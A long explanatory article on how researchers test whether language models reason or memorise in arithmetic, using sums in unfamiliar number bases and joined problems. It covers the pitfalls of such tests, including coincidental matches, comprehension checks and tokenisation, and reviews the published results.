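# Testing mathematical reasoning with unfamiliar number bases and concatenated problems

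## What the tests try to tell apart

A mathematics benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, and a language model's score is the share it gets right. Work on altered problems often uses three public sets. GSM8K holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. One example, given in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), is to find how many pages a man writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. The answer is 624. MATH500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of American high-school competition problems in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a harder competition, and a benchmark based on it usually uses the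 30 problems from one year.

The usual score is Pass@1, the share of problems a model solves on its first attempt. Most models generate text partly at random, so a second attempt can produce a different answer. Some studies therefore report Pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. A high Pass@k does not mean the model can identify the correct answer among its attempts.

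A model may score highly because it has a general method that would work on any problem of the kind tested. Part of the score may instead come from memorisation, which here means answering from stored problem-answer pairs or from routines that work only under familiar conditions. The answers on the unaltered benchmark look the same either way.

### Stored answers and familiar routines

Public benchmarks are on the open web, often next to their solutions, and developers train models on web text. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for memorized problems by cutting each question short and letting models continue it. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete questions. For Llama3.1-8B, a Meta model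 of similar size, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. When one prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the related model Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest of the question, which concerns when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and reached the correct answer, 7. Llama made up a different question, about divisors, and answered that.

Mathematical skill does not enable a model to reconstruct the second half of a question from the first. Some endings can be guessed, and Llama's 3.8% completion rate gives a rough estimate of how many. The dates of the problems also suggest memorization, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the shortened AIME problems from 2024 and none from 2025. The experiment does not show how often the model relies on memorized material when it is given the whole question and could also work out the answer.

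Mathematics may be especially prone to memorisation. *MatheMagic* (2025) argues that mathematical text has little variety in its symbols and structure, so combinations of them are easy to memorise.

A model can also compute an answer rather than recall it, yet still depend on seeing the problem in a familiar format. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 open models the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. Weak Italian may explain part of the low Italian score, but weak English is unlikely to explain the English one. The researchers also traced which internal units each model used for problems in digits. When a model solved a problem in words, it tended to use those same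 units, and when it didn't use them, it almost always failed. So the models had a routine for adding, but number words often didn't trigger it.

The opposite failure also occurs, when a problem looks familiar and a model applies a method that no longer works. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made small edits to hard MATH problems so that the original solution stopped working. In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random to give a presentation, and the question asks for the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. Ten of the 120 possible groups qualify, so the answer is 1/12. In the edited version, the three present in a particular order, and the question asks for the probability that the first sat next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still sit consecutively, but now with the second presenter in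 the middle, which reduces the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, got the edited problem wrong in 10 of 20 trials. In about three of those, it reduced the new question to the old one and answered 1/12.

### A continuum, and the part that exposure plays

One model used a sound method on some attempts at a problem and a method that no longer applied on others. This makes it hard to divide models cleanly into those that reason and those that memorise. Memorisation and general method look more like the ends of a continuum, and much of the evidence falls between them.

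Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined the internals of four language models to see how they solve short arithmetic problems. They found a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each respond to one numerical pattern, rather than a general algorithm, such as column-by-column addition, or a table of stored answers. For 226 − 68, one unit responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every answer in that range. Other units raise the scores of answers that fit other patterns, and 158 ends up with the highest score. Rules like these can solve problems that were not in the training data, which a table cannot. But rules learned on decimal numbers would probably keep producing decimal answers when the base changes.

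Results on whole benchmarks are also mixed. Zhang and colleagues commissioned 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K and found that accuracy dropped by up to 8%, though the strongest models of the time hardly dropped at all. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 6% and still solved more than half of the new problems. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested models on altered tasks, including addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, and also concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. Models did worse on the altered tasks, but those that were strong on the usual version tended to be strong on the altered one, which suggests some shared skill.

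Exposure, meaning how often a problem or others of the same kind appeared in a model's training data, is also a matter of degree. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) compared accuracy on arithmetic and unit conversion with how common each question's terms were in the training text. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher on the most frequent tenth of terms than on the rarest tenth. This is a correlation, and the models are old, but the gap is large enough that anyone reading a benchmark score should consider exposure.

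A model can be highly exposed to a benchmark without any test questions leaking into its training data. Developers may collect training problems that resemble the benchmark, or keep whichever version of the model scores best on it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that either practice can inflate the model's score.

A new word problem in the style of GSM8K is unseen, but it resembles thousands of problems in the training data. It will expose a model that relies on stored answers, but a model that has learned a routine for problems of that form will still pass. To expose the routine, the tester has to move towards out-of-distribution tasks, which differ in kind from most of the training data.

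### One sum in base 7

The number base is convenient to change in arithmetic. In positional notation, a digit's value depends on its place. In base 10, each place is worth ten times the place to its right, so 254 means 2 × 100 + 5 × 10 + 4. In base 7, the places are worth 1, 7, 49 and so on, the digits are 0 to 6, and a column that reaches 7 carries 1 to the next column.

Take 254 + 163, with both numbers in base 7:

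- Right column: 4 + 3 is seven. Write 0 and carry 1.
- Middle column: 5 + 6 + 1 is twelve, which is one seven and five left over. Write 5 and carry 1.
- Left column: 2 + 1 + 1 is four. Write 4.

In base 7, the sum of 254 and 163 is 450. In decimal, 254 is 2 × 49 + 5 × 7 + 4 = 137, and 163 is 1 × 49 + 6 × 7 + 3 = 94. Their sum is 231, which equals 4 × 49 + 5 × 7 + 0, or 450 in base 7.

A model that ignores the base and adds as usual writes 417. This mistake is easy to spot because base 7 has no digit 7. A model might also answer 231, which is the correct sum written in base 10. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) count that kind of answer as an error in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* Their base-7 prompts state the carrying rule, and for 5 + 6 they accept 14 and reject 11.

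Wu and colleagues (2023) treat a task as a function whose output depends on both the input and background conditions, such as the base. For addition, f₁₀(254, 163) = 417 and f₇(254, 163) = 450. The input and the procedure of adding columns and carrying are the same, but the output differs, so a stored decimal answer doesn't help in base 7.

### Two problems in one prompt

The other alteration leaves the notation alone but concatenates independent problems into one prompt, and the model must answer all of them in one response. Liu and colleagues pair two problems from MATH500. The first asks how many tens digits B make the two-digit number B6 a perfect square, and the answer is 2, since 16 and 36 both work. The second asks for the greatest integer below (√7 + √5)⁶, which is 13,535. A response counts as correct only if it contains both answers.

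With linked problems, the model needs the answer to one problem to state or solve the next. Suppose the first question stays as it is and the second becomes "Let X be your answer to question 1. For how many whole numbers n greater than 1 is 2 to the power 12X a perfect nth power?" With X = 2 the number is 2²⁴, n must divide 24, and the answer is 7. A model that overlooked 16 would use X = 1 and answer 5, even though it made no mistake in solving the second question.

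These formats test for different kinds of memorisation. Concatenation keeps the wording of each problem intact, so a model may well still recall a memorised answer, but it no longer gets the problems one at a time. Linking also rewrites the second problem, and a model is much less likely to have seen the new wording before.

### The inference and its premises

The argument behind all these tests is short. Call the task in its usual form the default condition, and the same task after a change to one rule or format the altered condition. If the model's method is general and the altered task is equally hard, accuracy should hold. If accuracy falls, something specific to the default condition was helping. The measure of the fall is the default-altered gap, default accuracy minus altered accuracy: a model that scored 95% in base 10 and 60% in base 7 would have a gap of 35 points. (For joined problems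 the comparison needs an allowance, because two right answers are harder to get than one whatever the format.)

A gap between scores on the familiar and altered conditions could come from stored answers, a decimal-only routine or a formatting habit, and the gap alone does not show which. It shows only that either the model's method is not general or at least one of these assumptions is false: that the two conditions are equally difficult, that the model understood the altered rule, that the altered form was rare in training, and that the scoring was fair to both conditions. If the altered task is harder, the model misread the rule, or the marking rejects more correct answers in the altered condition, the gap is too wide and the excess is wrongly attributed to memorisation. If the altered form was common in training, the gap is too narrow.

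The hardest premise to establish is probably that the tasks are equally difficult. Wu and colleagues chose bases close to 10 partly for this reason, and they concede that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. Base 11 has one more digit than base 10, and sums in base 9 have more digits on average. People would probably also add more slowly in base 9, but few would conclude from this that those people had never understood addition.

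A model may miss the words "in base 7" or fail to understand them. A comprehension check is a simpler question that tests for this. In the 2023 study, the model is asked for the next whole number after a given one. In base 7, the number after 26 is 30. A model that answers 27 has not understood the rule, so its errors on longer sums reveal little about how it adds.

The 2023 study assumes only that its altered tasks were less common in the training data than the default versions, not that they were absent. Bases 8 and 16 are routine in computing, so good accuracy in them may reflect exposure during training. Rare bases can also become more common in later training data if it includes published tests that use them.

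Scoring methods can affect the results. For answers that are not plain numbers, Liu and colleagues compare text after removing spaces and capitals, so a correct expression in a different form can count as wrong. When their program cannot find the two labelled answers in a response to a pair, it may take the first two numbers it finds. Zhang and colleagues had to raise their token limit, the maximum length of text a model may generate in one response, from 256 to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), because some models reached the limit before they finished their working. Such errors distort the gap between conditions only when they affect one condition more than the other, and they are more likely in the altered condition because of its longer working and odd notation.

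## Writing an arithmetic test in another base

A tester can deal with several of these problems while writing the questions. The first step is to choose the base, because it affects how familiar the task is, how long the numbers are and how easily a model can mistake them for decimal.

### Choosing the base and the size of the numbers

Bases below 10 need no new symbols, so a base-7 problem such as "66 + 50" looks like a decimal one. Bases above 10 need extra digits, usually letters. Base 11 uses A for ten, and base 16 uses A to F for ten to fifteen. A letter makes it obvious that a number isn't decimal, but it is also unfamiliar, as is the new carrying rule. When Wu and colleagues put one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, did worse in bases 11 and 16 than it had with no example, and they suspect the letters were the reason.

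Exposure also differs between bases. Bases 2, 8 and 16 are common in computing, while bases 7, 9 and 11 have few everyday uses. Bases 8 and 9 make a good pair to compare because the arithmetic is about equally hard in both, so a large difference in accuracy would point to exposure as the cause.

The tester also has to decide whether to match the base-7 and base-10 problems by value or by digit count. A number needs about 1.18 times as many digits in base 7 as in base 10 (the ratio is log 10 / log 7), so a ten-digit decimal number usually becomes a twelve-digit one. Matching by value therefore gives the base-7 sums more columns and more chances for error. Matching by digit count keeps the number of columns the same but makes the values smaller, since two-digit numbers in base 7 run only from 7 to 48 in decimal. Liu and colleagues match by digit count, using numbers of one to ten digits. That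 seems the better choice for bare sums, because the number of columns determines how many steps column addition takes. Matching by value makes more sense when the quantities come from an existing word problem.

By another measure, base 7 is easier than base 10 because its single-digit multiplication table has 49 entries instead of 100. But a model trained mostly on decimal text may have to override what it already knows, such as that 3 × 4 is 12, which is written 15 in base 7.

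Using small numbers also limits the number of possible questions. Base 7 has 42 two-digit numbers, which give 1,764 ordered two-digit sums, compared with 8,100 in base 10. A tester can run all 1,764, but if the tester publishes the full list, it could end up in the next model's training data.

### Sums that look the same in both bases

In base 7, 23 + 41 = 64. The decimal answer is also 64, so this item can't distinguish a model that adds in base 7 from one that ignores the base. A coincidental match is an item like this, whose correct answer looks the same under the default and the altered rule.

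A base-7 sum is a coincidental match exactly when no column carries in base 7. If every column adds up to 6 or less, the digits of the answer are the column totals in both bases. If any column reaches 7, nothing has carried into the rightmost such column in either base. Its total t lies between 7 and 12, because no digit exceeds 6. The answer's digit in that column is t − 7 in base 7. In base 10, it is t if t is below 10, and t − 10 otherwise. Neither equals t − 7, so the two answers differ.

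Counting digit pairs gives the share of such items among random two-digit sums. The units digits run from 0 to 6, which makes 49 pairs, and 28 of them add up to 6 or less. The leading digits run from 1 to 6, since a two-digit number can't start with 0, and 15 of those 36 pairs add up to 6 or less. Both columns have to stay below 7, so the share is

28/49 × 15/36 ≈ 0.238, or about 24%.

A model that always adds in decimal would therefore score about 24% on an unfiltered test. Coincidental matches also raise the scores of better models, but by less. If a model scores 60% overall and gets every coincidental match right, its accuracy on the other items is (0.60 − 0.238) / 0.762, or about 47.5%.

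The share of coincidental matches also changes with length and base. Liu and colleagues draw their one-digit operands from 1 to 6 and describe no filter, so 15 of the 36 possible sums, or 42%, would match by coincidence. The share is about 14% for three-digit sums and about 0.3% for ten-digit sums. A model that ignored the base would therefore appear to get worse as sums got longer, even though its method stayed the same. The next table gives the two-digit figures for several bases. Above base 10, a sum matches only if it contains no letters and no column reaches 10.

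| Base | Entries in the single-digit table | Digits needed, relative to base 10 | Coincidental matches among two-digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3.32 | 0% |
| 7 | 49 | 1.18 | 24% |
| 8 | 64 | 1.11 | 24% |
| 9 | 81 | 1.05 | 24% |
| 11 | 121 | 0.96 | 16% |
| 16 | 256 | 0.83 | 3% |

Without a filter, a model that can only add in decimal can score up to 21 points higher in base 9 than in base 16.

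Wu and colleagues drop every sum whose answer is the same in base 10. The safest way is to compute both answers and compare them as text, which also works for multiplication. In bases below 10, every remaining sum carries at least once, while about 24% of random two-digit decimal sums never carry (55/100 × 36/81). If the tester filters only the altered condition, its sums are harder on average, and the gap between the default and altered conditions widens for a reason unrelated to memorisation. The tester can remove this difference by requiring at least one carry in the decimal sums too.

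A tester can also keep the coincidental matches and report accuracy on them separately. Decimal carrying can't cause errors on these items, so their error rate measures how often other problems occur, such as a failed conversion or a badly formatted answer.

### What the prompt should state

Published prompts differ in how much of the rule they explain. Wu and colleagues list the digits and tell the model to assume that all numbers are in the given base, but they don't explain carrying. Liu and colleagues explain carrying and ask for the final answer in base 7 inside a box. The base-7 prompt in *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond* (2025) is much more detailed, with instructions to pad the shorter number with zeros, add from right to left, and deal with any carry left at the end, all "without converting to base-10".

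How much the prompt should explain depends on the claim being tested. If the tester wants to know whether a model's method of adding is general, it makes sense to list the digits, because a model with a general method could otherwise fail by misinterpreting "base 7". Stating the carrying rule is also reasonable. Giving a full procedure is more doubtful, since it supplies the method the test is meant to detect, and a high score may then show only that the model can follow instructions. The base-10 prompt should explain the same things about base 10 in the same words, so that the two conditions differ only in the base.

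The prompt must also fix the base of the answer. If it asks only for "the answer" to 66 + 50 in base 7, marking 83 wrong is harsh, since that is the correct sum in decimal. If it asks for the answer in base 7, a model that replies 83 has failed to follow an instruction rather than added wrongly. Three kinds of wrong answer to this question are worth recording separately: 83, the decimal value; 116, the sum that results from ignoring the base; and anything else. A scorer can't rely on digits above 6 to find sums that ignore the base, because 116 has none, so it has to compute that sum for every item.

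### Checking that the model has understood the base

A model may misinterpret even a clear prompt, so the test needs a comprehension check. Wu and colleagues' next-number question is convenient because it requires almost no calculation. For each base, they took the 100 smallest numbers ending in the highest digit and 100 ending in 0. In base 7, the number after 66 is 100, because both digits roll over, and the number after 40 is 41.

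The check needs both halves. A model that carries every time would pass on the numbers ending in 6 and fail on those ending in 0. A model that ignores the base would wrongly answer 67 after 66 but correctly answer 41 after 40. Each would score 50%, so that score means no understanding, and a tester should report the two halves separately.

The check should describe the base in the same words as the main task, since it tests whether the model understands that description. Wu and colleagues do this, but their check also tells the model to count through the few preceding numbers and continue the sequence, help that the addition prompt doesn't give. A model could pass the check by counting and still not apply the base when it adds.

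Passing the check also shows only part of the knowledge that addition requires. Going from 26 to 30 requires knowing that 6 + 1 makes 10 in base 7, but not that 5 + 6 makes 14. A tester could add a second check with the 21 single-digit sums that carry. If a model gets these right but fails on two-digit sums, it is probably having trouble combining the columns. If it gets them wrong, the tester learns little more from trying longer sums. Wu and colleagues admit that they rely on intuition to decide which questions are simpler, and that a check can be hard in its own right. A low score on the first check therefore doesn't establish why a model makes errors on the main task, and a high score rules out only the most basic misunderstanding.

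### Two ways to add 66 and 50

A model that has understood the base can get to the answer by two routes. Take 66 + 50 in base 7. Working column by column:

- Units: 6 + 0 is 6. Write 6.
- Sevens: 6 + 5 is eleven, which is one seven and four left over. Write 4 and carry 1.
- The carried 1 goes in front, and the answer is 146.

The other route goes through decimal:

- 66 is 6 × 7 + 6 = 48, and 50 is 5 × 7 + 0 = 35.
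- 48 + 35 = 83.
- 83 is 1 × 49 + 4 × 7 + 6, so the answer is again 146.

In the conversion route, the model adds 48 + 35 in decimal. It can do this with stored answers or with the kind of decimal heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found. Converting the numbers takes only decimal multiplication and division, so a model that cannot carry in base 7 can still get full marks, provided it uses the correct place values.

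Whether converting to base 10 and back spoils the test depends on what the tester wants to learn. Conversion is valid in any base, so it is fine if the tester only wants correct base-7 sums. But a high score reached this way doesn't show that the model's routine for adding is independent of the base. Wu and colleagues discuss a similar case in music, where a model asked for a note of a melody in an unusual key could recall the melody in its usual key and then transpose it. The extra step makes the task harder, so a lower score might reflect the difficulty rather than overfitting. They reply that depending on transposition may itself be a sign of overfitting to the usual key. The same reply seems fair for number bases, though Wu and colleagues count bases among the changes that a model can't undo with a simple mapping back to the default.

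Adding column by column also uses some decimal knowledge. In the example, the model still has to work out 6 + 5 = 11 before it subtracts 7. However, it needs decimal facts only for single digits, and it carries in base 7.

A written transcript usually shows which route a model took. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) prints two responses to this sum from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to write out long working before its answer. In one response, which the researchers made the model begin with the word "Okay", it converts both numbers, finds 83, and converts back to 146. It then adds in columns as a check and gets 146 again. The numbers 48, 35 and 83 are evidence of conversion because they never appear in the column working. A tester with thousands of transcripts could search for the decimal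 values of the operands, then read a sample to see how often the search is wrong.

In the other response, which the model began in its own way, it adds in columns, correctly writes 6, then correctly writes 4 and carries 1. Those digits make 146, but the model answers 116, the decimal sum of 66 and 50. Perhaps the familiar decimal answer overrode the working, or perhaps the model put the digits together badly and got 116 by coincidence. One transcript isn't enough to tell which. It does show that a model can write out the right steps and give an answer that doesn't follow from them, so the written steps aren't always the source of the answer.

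Nguyen and colleagues found that starting a model's working with a word like "Okay" raised accuracy on sums in unfamiliar bases by up to 60%. Such openings tended to make the models check and revise their work, so a low score may partly reflect how little a model checks its work by default.

A prompt that forbids conversion, like the one in *Learning-at-Criticality*, prevents it only if the model obeys. Qwen2.5-7B typically failed under that prompt before further training. For 3304461 + 1555230, it gave 1355266 instead of 5163021. Its answer is smaller than the first number and isn't the decimal sum either, so the model had lost track of the procedure rather than just ignored the base. Conversion would also be laborious for these seven-digit numbers, which have place values up to 117,649, but it is easy for two-digit numbers. A tester could run the same items with and without the ban to see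 how much accuracy depends on being allowed to convert.

### Tokens, scripts and number formats

Some errors come from how a model receives numbers rather than from the method it uses to calculate. A tokeniser splits text into tokens, and the model looks up a vector, a stored list of numbers, for each one. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compares how tokenisers split numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) receives up to three digits in one token, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro receives each digit separately.

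Column addition works on individual digits, but models with multi-digit tokens can still add accurately in decimal. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), two Llama 3 models with multi-digit tokens got every simple addition right, and Gemma 2 9B, with single-digit tokens, scored 98.5%. These models had seen a great deal of decimal arithmetic, so we can't infer from this result how well they would add in base 7 with the same tokens.

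There is some evidence that number tokens carry decimal information in particular. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) tested whether a simple linear classifier could recover a number's remainder from its token vector, for numbers up to 999. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, Llama-3.2-1B scored 99.8 for division by 10 and −7.1 for division by 7. The remainder after dividing by 10 is a number's last decimal digit, and the remainder after dividing by 7 is its last digit in base 7. So the final 3 is easy to read from the vector for 83, but the final 6 of 146, which is 83 in base 7, is not. A model that converts between decimal and base 7 has to compute that 6. Column addition is less affected because it uses the written digits, and the last written digit of 66 is 6 in any base. The test covers only the vectors that go into the model, and later stages may well compute the missing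 remainder.

Tokenisation alone can also decide whether an answer is right. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) kept the text of each prompt identical and changed only how it was split into tokens. Their model always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling did not affect the results. It solved some GSM8K problems under an unusual split that it had missed under the standard one, though unusual splits could also lower accuracy on easy problems. With an open model, a tester can control how numbers are split, for example by giving every digit its own token in both conditions. With a closed model, the best precaution is probably to use a base below 10 and a fixed digit count, which should give about the same number of tokens in base 7 as in base 10. The letters used in bases above 10 are likely to change how numbers are split.

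The symbols themselves matter even more. Reddy and colleagues wrote 336 arithmetic problems in the usual digits and in 20 other scripts, such as Devanagari and Thai, and gave them to four large models from 2024 and 2025. Although the quantities and the base stayed the same, accuracy fell by about 66–87% on average, depending on the model. The models could usually read the digits, naming the script correctly in 94–96% of cases and translating numbers into ordinary digits correctly in 77–92%. Naming the script in the prompt did not noticeably help, while a list matching each digit to its usual form helped most. However, the prompts asked for only the answer, and accuracy might have fallen much less if the models had been able to write the numbers in ordinary digits first.

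Punctuation also affected accuracy. The models did best with numbers like 922,436.38 and worst with the European form 922.436,38. After controlling for the operation and the length of the numbers, the European form cut the odds of a correct answer to about a tenth, and each additional token per digit cut them by about 40%. That fits the view that splitting numbers finely reduces accuracy, as does the poor performance on formatted numbers of Gemini, which receives numbers as single digits. But Qwen3 4B also receives single digits and had the highest accuracy of the small models in the same study, so tokenisation can't be the whole explanation.

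Numbers in a base-7 test should have no separators, and the answer format should be as simple as possible. Reddy and colleagues found that just requiring the answer in the same format as the question lowered accuracy. Describing the format in words barely helped, but two worked examples raised accuracy by 20–60%. A tester who adds examples to the base-7 prompt should therefore add the same number to the decimal prompt.

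## Comparing accuracy across number bases

The best-known comparison of number bases is Wu and colleagues' 2023 arithmetic experiment. The models tested are now old, but later studies still reuse the experiment's design and data.

### How the 2023 experiment worked

Wu and colleagues call the background conditions of a task, such as the number base, its "world". Most benchmarks keep the world fixed and use new inputs, as Zhang and colleagues did when they commissioned new grade-school problems. Wu and colleagues' 2023 study varies the world instead. One part of the prompt gives the task and input, and another describes the world.

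Addition was one of 11 tasks. In another, models had to work out the output of programs in an invented version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 24.8%. Models also judged whether chess openings were legal when the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

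For addition, the researchers drew 1,000 two-digit sums separately for each of bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Claude 1.3 from Anthropic, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. Each model answered once under a plain prompt and once under a prompt that added "Let's think step by step", which encourages a model to write out its working. GPT-4 did best overall:

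| Base | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 100.0% |

With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4's accuracy was lower than in base 10 by about 60 points in base 9 and 24 points in base 16. With 1,000 sums per base, sampling error is only about 3 points either way. Base 16 gives the clearest evidence that the gap is not just due to misunderstanding the base, because GPT-4 answered all 200 comprehension questions correctly and still missed 26% of the sums. In base 9 it missed 20 of the 200 questions, but misunderstanding the base on a tenth of the sums would explain only a small part of the gap.

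The other three models scored at least 98.7% in base 10 under the plain prompt, but they did far worse in every other base. The full results for the altered bases are:

| Model and prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain | 82.3% | 23.4% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-3.5, plain | 8.3% | 6.6% | 3.8% | 17.7% |
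| GPT-3.5, step by step | 12.6% | 9.8% | 2.7% | 17.7% |
| Claude, plain | 22.3% | 0.2% | 6.6% | 32.4% |
| Claude, step by step | 1.4% | 0.9% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| PaLM-2, plain | 6.4% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 23.4% |
| PaLM-2, step by step | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

Some of these low scores are weak evidence about how the models add. On the base-9 comprehension check, Claude scored 47.5% and PaLM-2 53.5%, about what a model would score if it ignored the base. GPT-3.5's base-8 result is more informative, because it passed 96.5% of the check but got only 12.6% of the sums right with step-by-step prompting. Wu and colleagues argue that the failed checks are a sign of overfitting, because every model got a perfect score on the same check in base 10. That is a fair point about how well the models understand the base, but when a model fails the check, its sums can't show whether it would add correctly if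 it understood the base.

### Prompts that widened or narrowed the gap

Step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4's accuracy by 11 to 18 points in bases 9, 11 and 16 but lowered it by 22 points in base 8. It also lowered accuracy for Claude and PaLM-2 in most of the altered bases, and PaLM-2 dropped from 98.7% to 82.2% even in base 10. Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the drops. Asking for steps may lead a model to treat an easy problem as a hard one and overcomplicate it. Or a model may have memorised answers it can't derive, so it makes more mistakes when it has to write out the derivation. The second explanation would fit GPT-4's drop in base 8, which was probably common in its training data, but the experiment doesn't test either explanation.

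Worked examples had a much larger effect. With one example in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 8 rose from 60.2% to 97.3%. A single example is unlikely to teach a model to add in base 8, so GPT-4 probably could already do it and needed to see how to set out the working. In base 9, accuracy rose more slowly:

| Worked examples | Base 9 | Base 10 | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.6% | 98.2% | 59.6 |
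| 1 | 48.1% | 99.7% | 51.6 |
| 2 | 67.0% | 99.9% | 32.9 |
| 4 | 79.7% | 99.9% | 20.2 |
| 8 | 85.8% | 100.0% | 14.2 |
| 16 | 88.4% | 99.9% | 11.5 |

Going from 8 examples to 16 added less than 3 points, and Wu and colleagues conclude that more examples would probably not close the gap. The first rows matter at least as much to someone designing a test, because changing only the prompt removed about four fifths of the original gap. A gap measured under one prompt is therefore a poor estimate of what a model can do.

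### Longer sums

The researchers also gave GPT-4 longer sums, with step-by-step prompting and no examples. In base 10, accuracy fell from 98.2% for two digits to 87.1% for three and 83.4% for four. In base 9, it fell from 38.6% to 32.2% and then 14.6%. They attributed the slower decline in base 10 to memorisation, because extra complexity shouldn't matter much to a model that has stored the answers.

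This reading is doubtful if it means that GPT-4 memorized the answers to whole sums. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit decimal numbers, and its training data is very unlikely to have included most of them. It is more plausible that GPT-4 uses a routine for addition that works better in decimal.

Base 9's lower accuracy on two-digit sums can explain its steeper fall on longer ones. If a model gets each column right with the same probability, independently of the others, its accuracy on four-digit sums should be the square of its accuracy on two-digit sums. For base 9 that gives 0.386² = 14.9%, very close to the observed 14.6%. For base 10 it gives 96.4%, so GPT-4's decimal accuracy fell faster than the rule predicts. The rule is crude, because a wrong carry affects the next column, and it fits the three-digit results less well. But it shows why a model that often makes mistakes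 loses more accuracy on longer sums than one that rarely does, whatever the cause of the mistakes. Testers comparing declines across bases should allow for the different starting accuracies.

### Whether commoner bases are easier

Wu and colleagues report that all four models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, and they attribute this to bases 8 and 16 being more common. Closeness to base 10 would not explain the result, because bases 9 and 11 are closer to it.

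Their results mostly support the claim. Each of the eight rows for the altered bases allows four comparisons between a common base and a rare one, and accuracy is higher in the common base in 31 of the 32. The exception is Claude with step-by-step prompting, which scored 1.4% in base 8 and 4.0% in base 11. With 1,000 sums in each base, that difference is too large to put down to chance, but it is weak evidence against the claim because Claude failed almost completely in both bases. Some of the 31 supporting comparisons are weak evidence too. PaLM-2's step-by-step scores all lie between 0.5% and 1.2%, and the difference between GPT-4's 60.2% in base 8 and 56.5% in base 11 is within sampling error.

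GPT-4's other results are a bigger problem for the claim. On four-digit sums it scored 9.1% in base 16 and 14.6% in base 9. It also did worse in base 16 than in base 9 when the prompt contained two, four or eight worked examples, though the difference at eight was small. Base 16 evidently wasn't easier than base 9 in general, despite being common.

The evidence for the claim is stronger when each common base is compared with a rare one that has similar notation. Bases 8 and 9 use only familiar digits, while bases 11 and 16 also need letters. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 all did better in base 8 than in base 9, and better in base 16 than in base 11, under both prompts. GPT-4 showed the same order in every test with longer sums or worked examples, although its scores in bases 11 and 16 were nearly tied at four digits. The gap between bases 8 and 9 was especially large with one worked example,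 when GPT-4 scored 97.3% in base 8 and 48.1% in base 9 on nearly identical arithmetic.

The comparison between bases 11 and 16 is flawed because, after the researchers removed coincidental matches, about 22% of the base-16 sums would have needed no carry, compared with about 10% in base 11. (A sum such as 15 + 26 = 3B carries in decimal but not in base 16.) If GPT-4 got all the no-carry sums right, its accuracy on the rest with step-by-step prompting would be about 67% in base 16 and 52% in base 11. So fewer carries could explain part of the difference but not all.

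Wu and colleagues could not measure how often the models had seen each base in training, because the companies had not published the training data. They inferred it from the use of bases 8 and 16 in computing. Reddy and colleagues' finding that models calculate less accurately in uncommon scripts also suggests that exposure affects accuracy, but the scripts, like the bases, differ in more than how common they are.

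GPT-4's base-9 results illustrate the continuum between reasoning and reciting that Wu and colleagues describe. No sum in the test had the same answer in base 9 and base 10, so a model that always added in decimal would have scored zero. GPT-4 got 38.6% right, so it had some ability to add in base 9. But it passed 90% of the comprehension check and still missed most of the sums, so much of its near-perfect score in base 10 must have depended on the base.

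### Number puzzles in 15 bases

Two years later, newer models appeared to have no trouble with unfamiliar bases. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) gave models short puzzles in which symbols stand for digits. In the decimal version, A B = 51, A C = 57 and D B = 41, and the model has to find D C, which is 47. They also made versions for every base from 4 to 19 except 10, in which the symbols stood for digits in that base but the numbers were still written in decimal. Each puzzle appeared once with letters and once with random strings instead.

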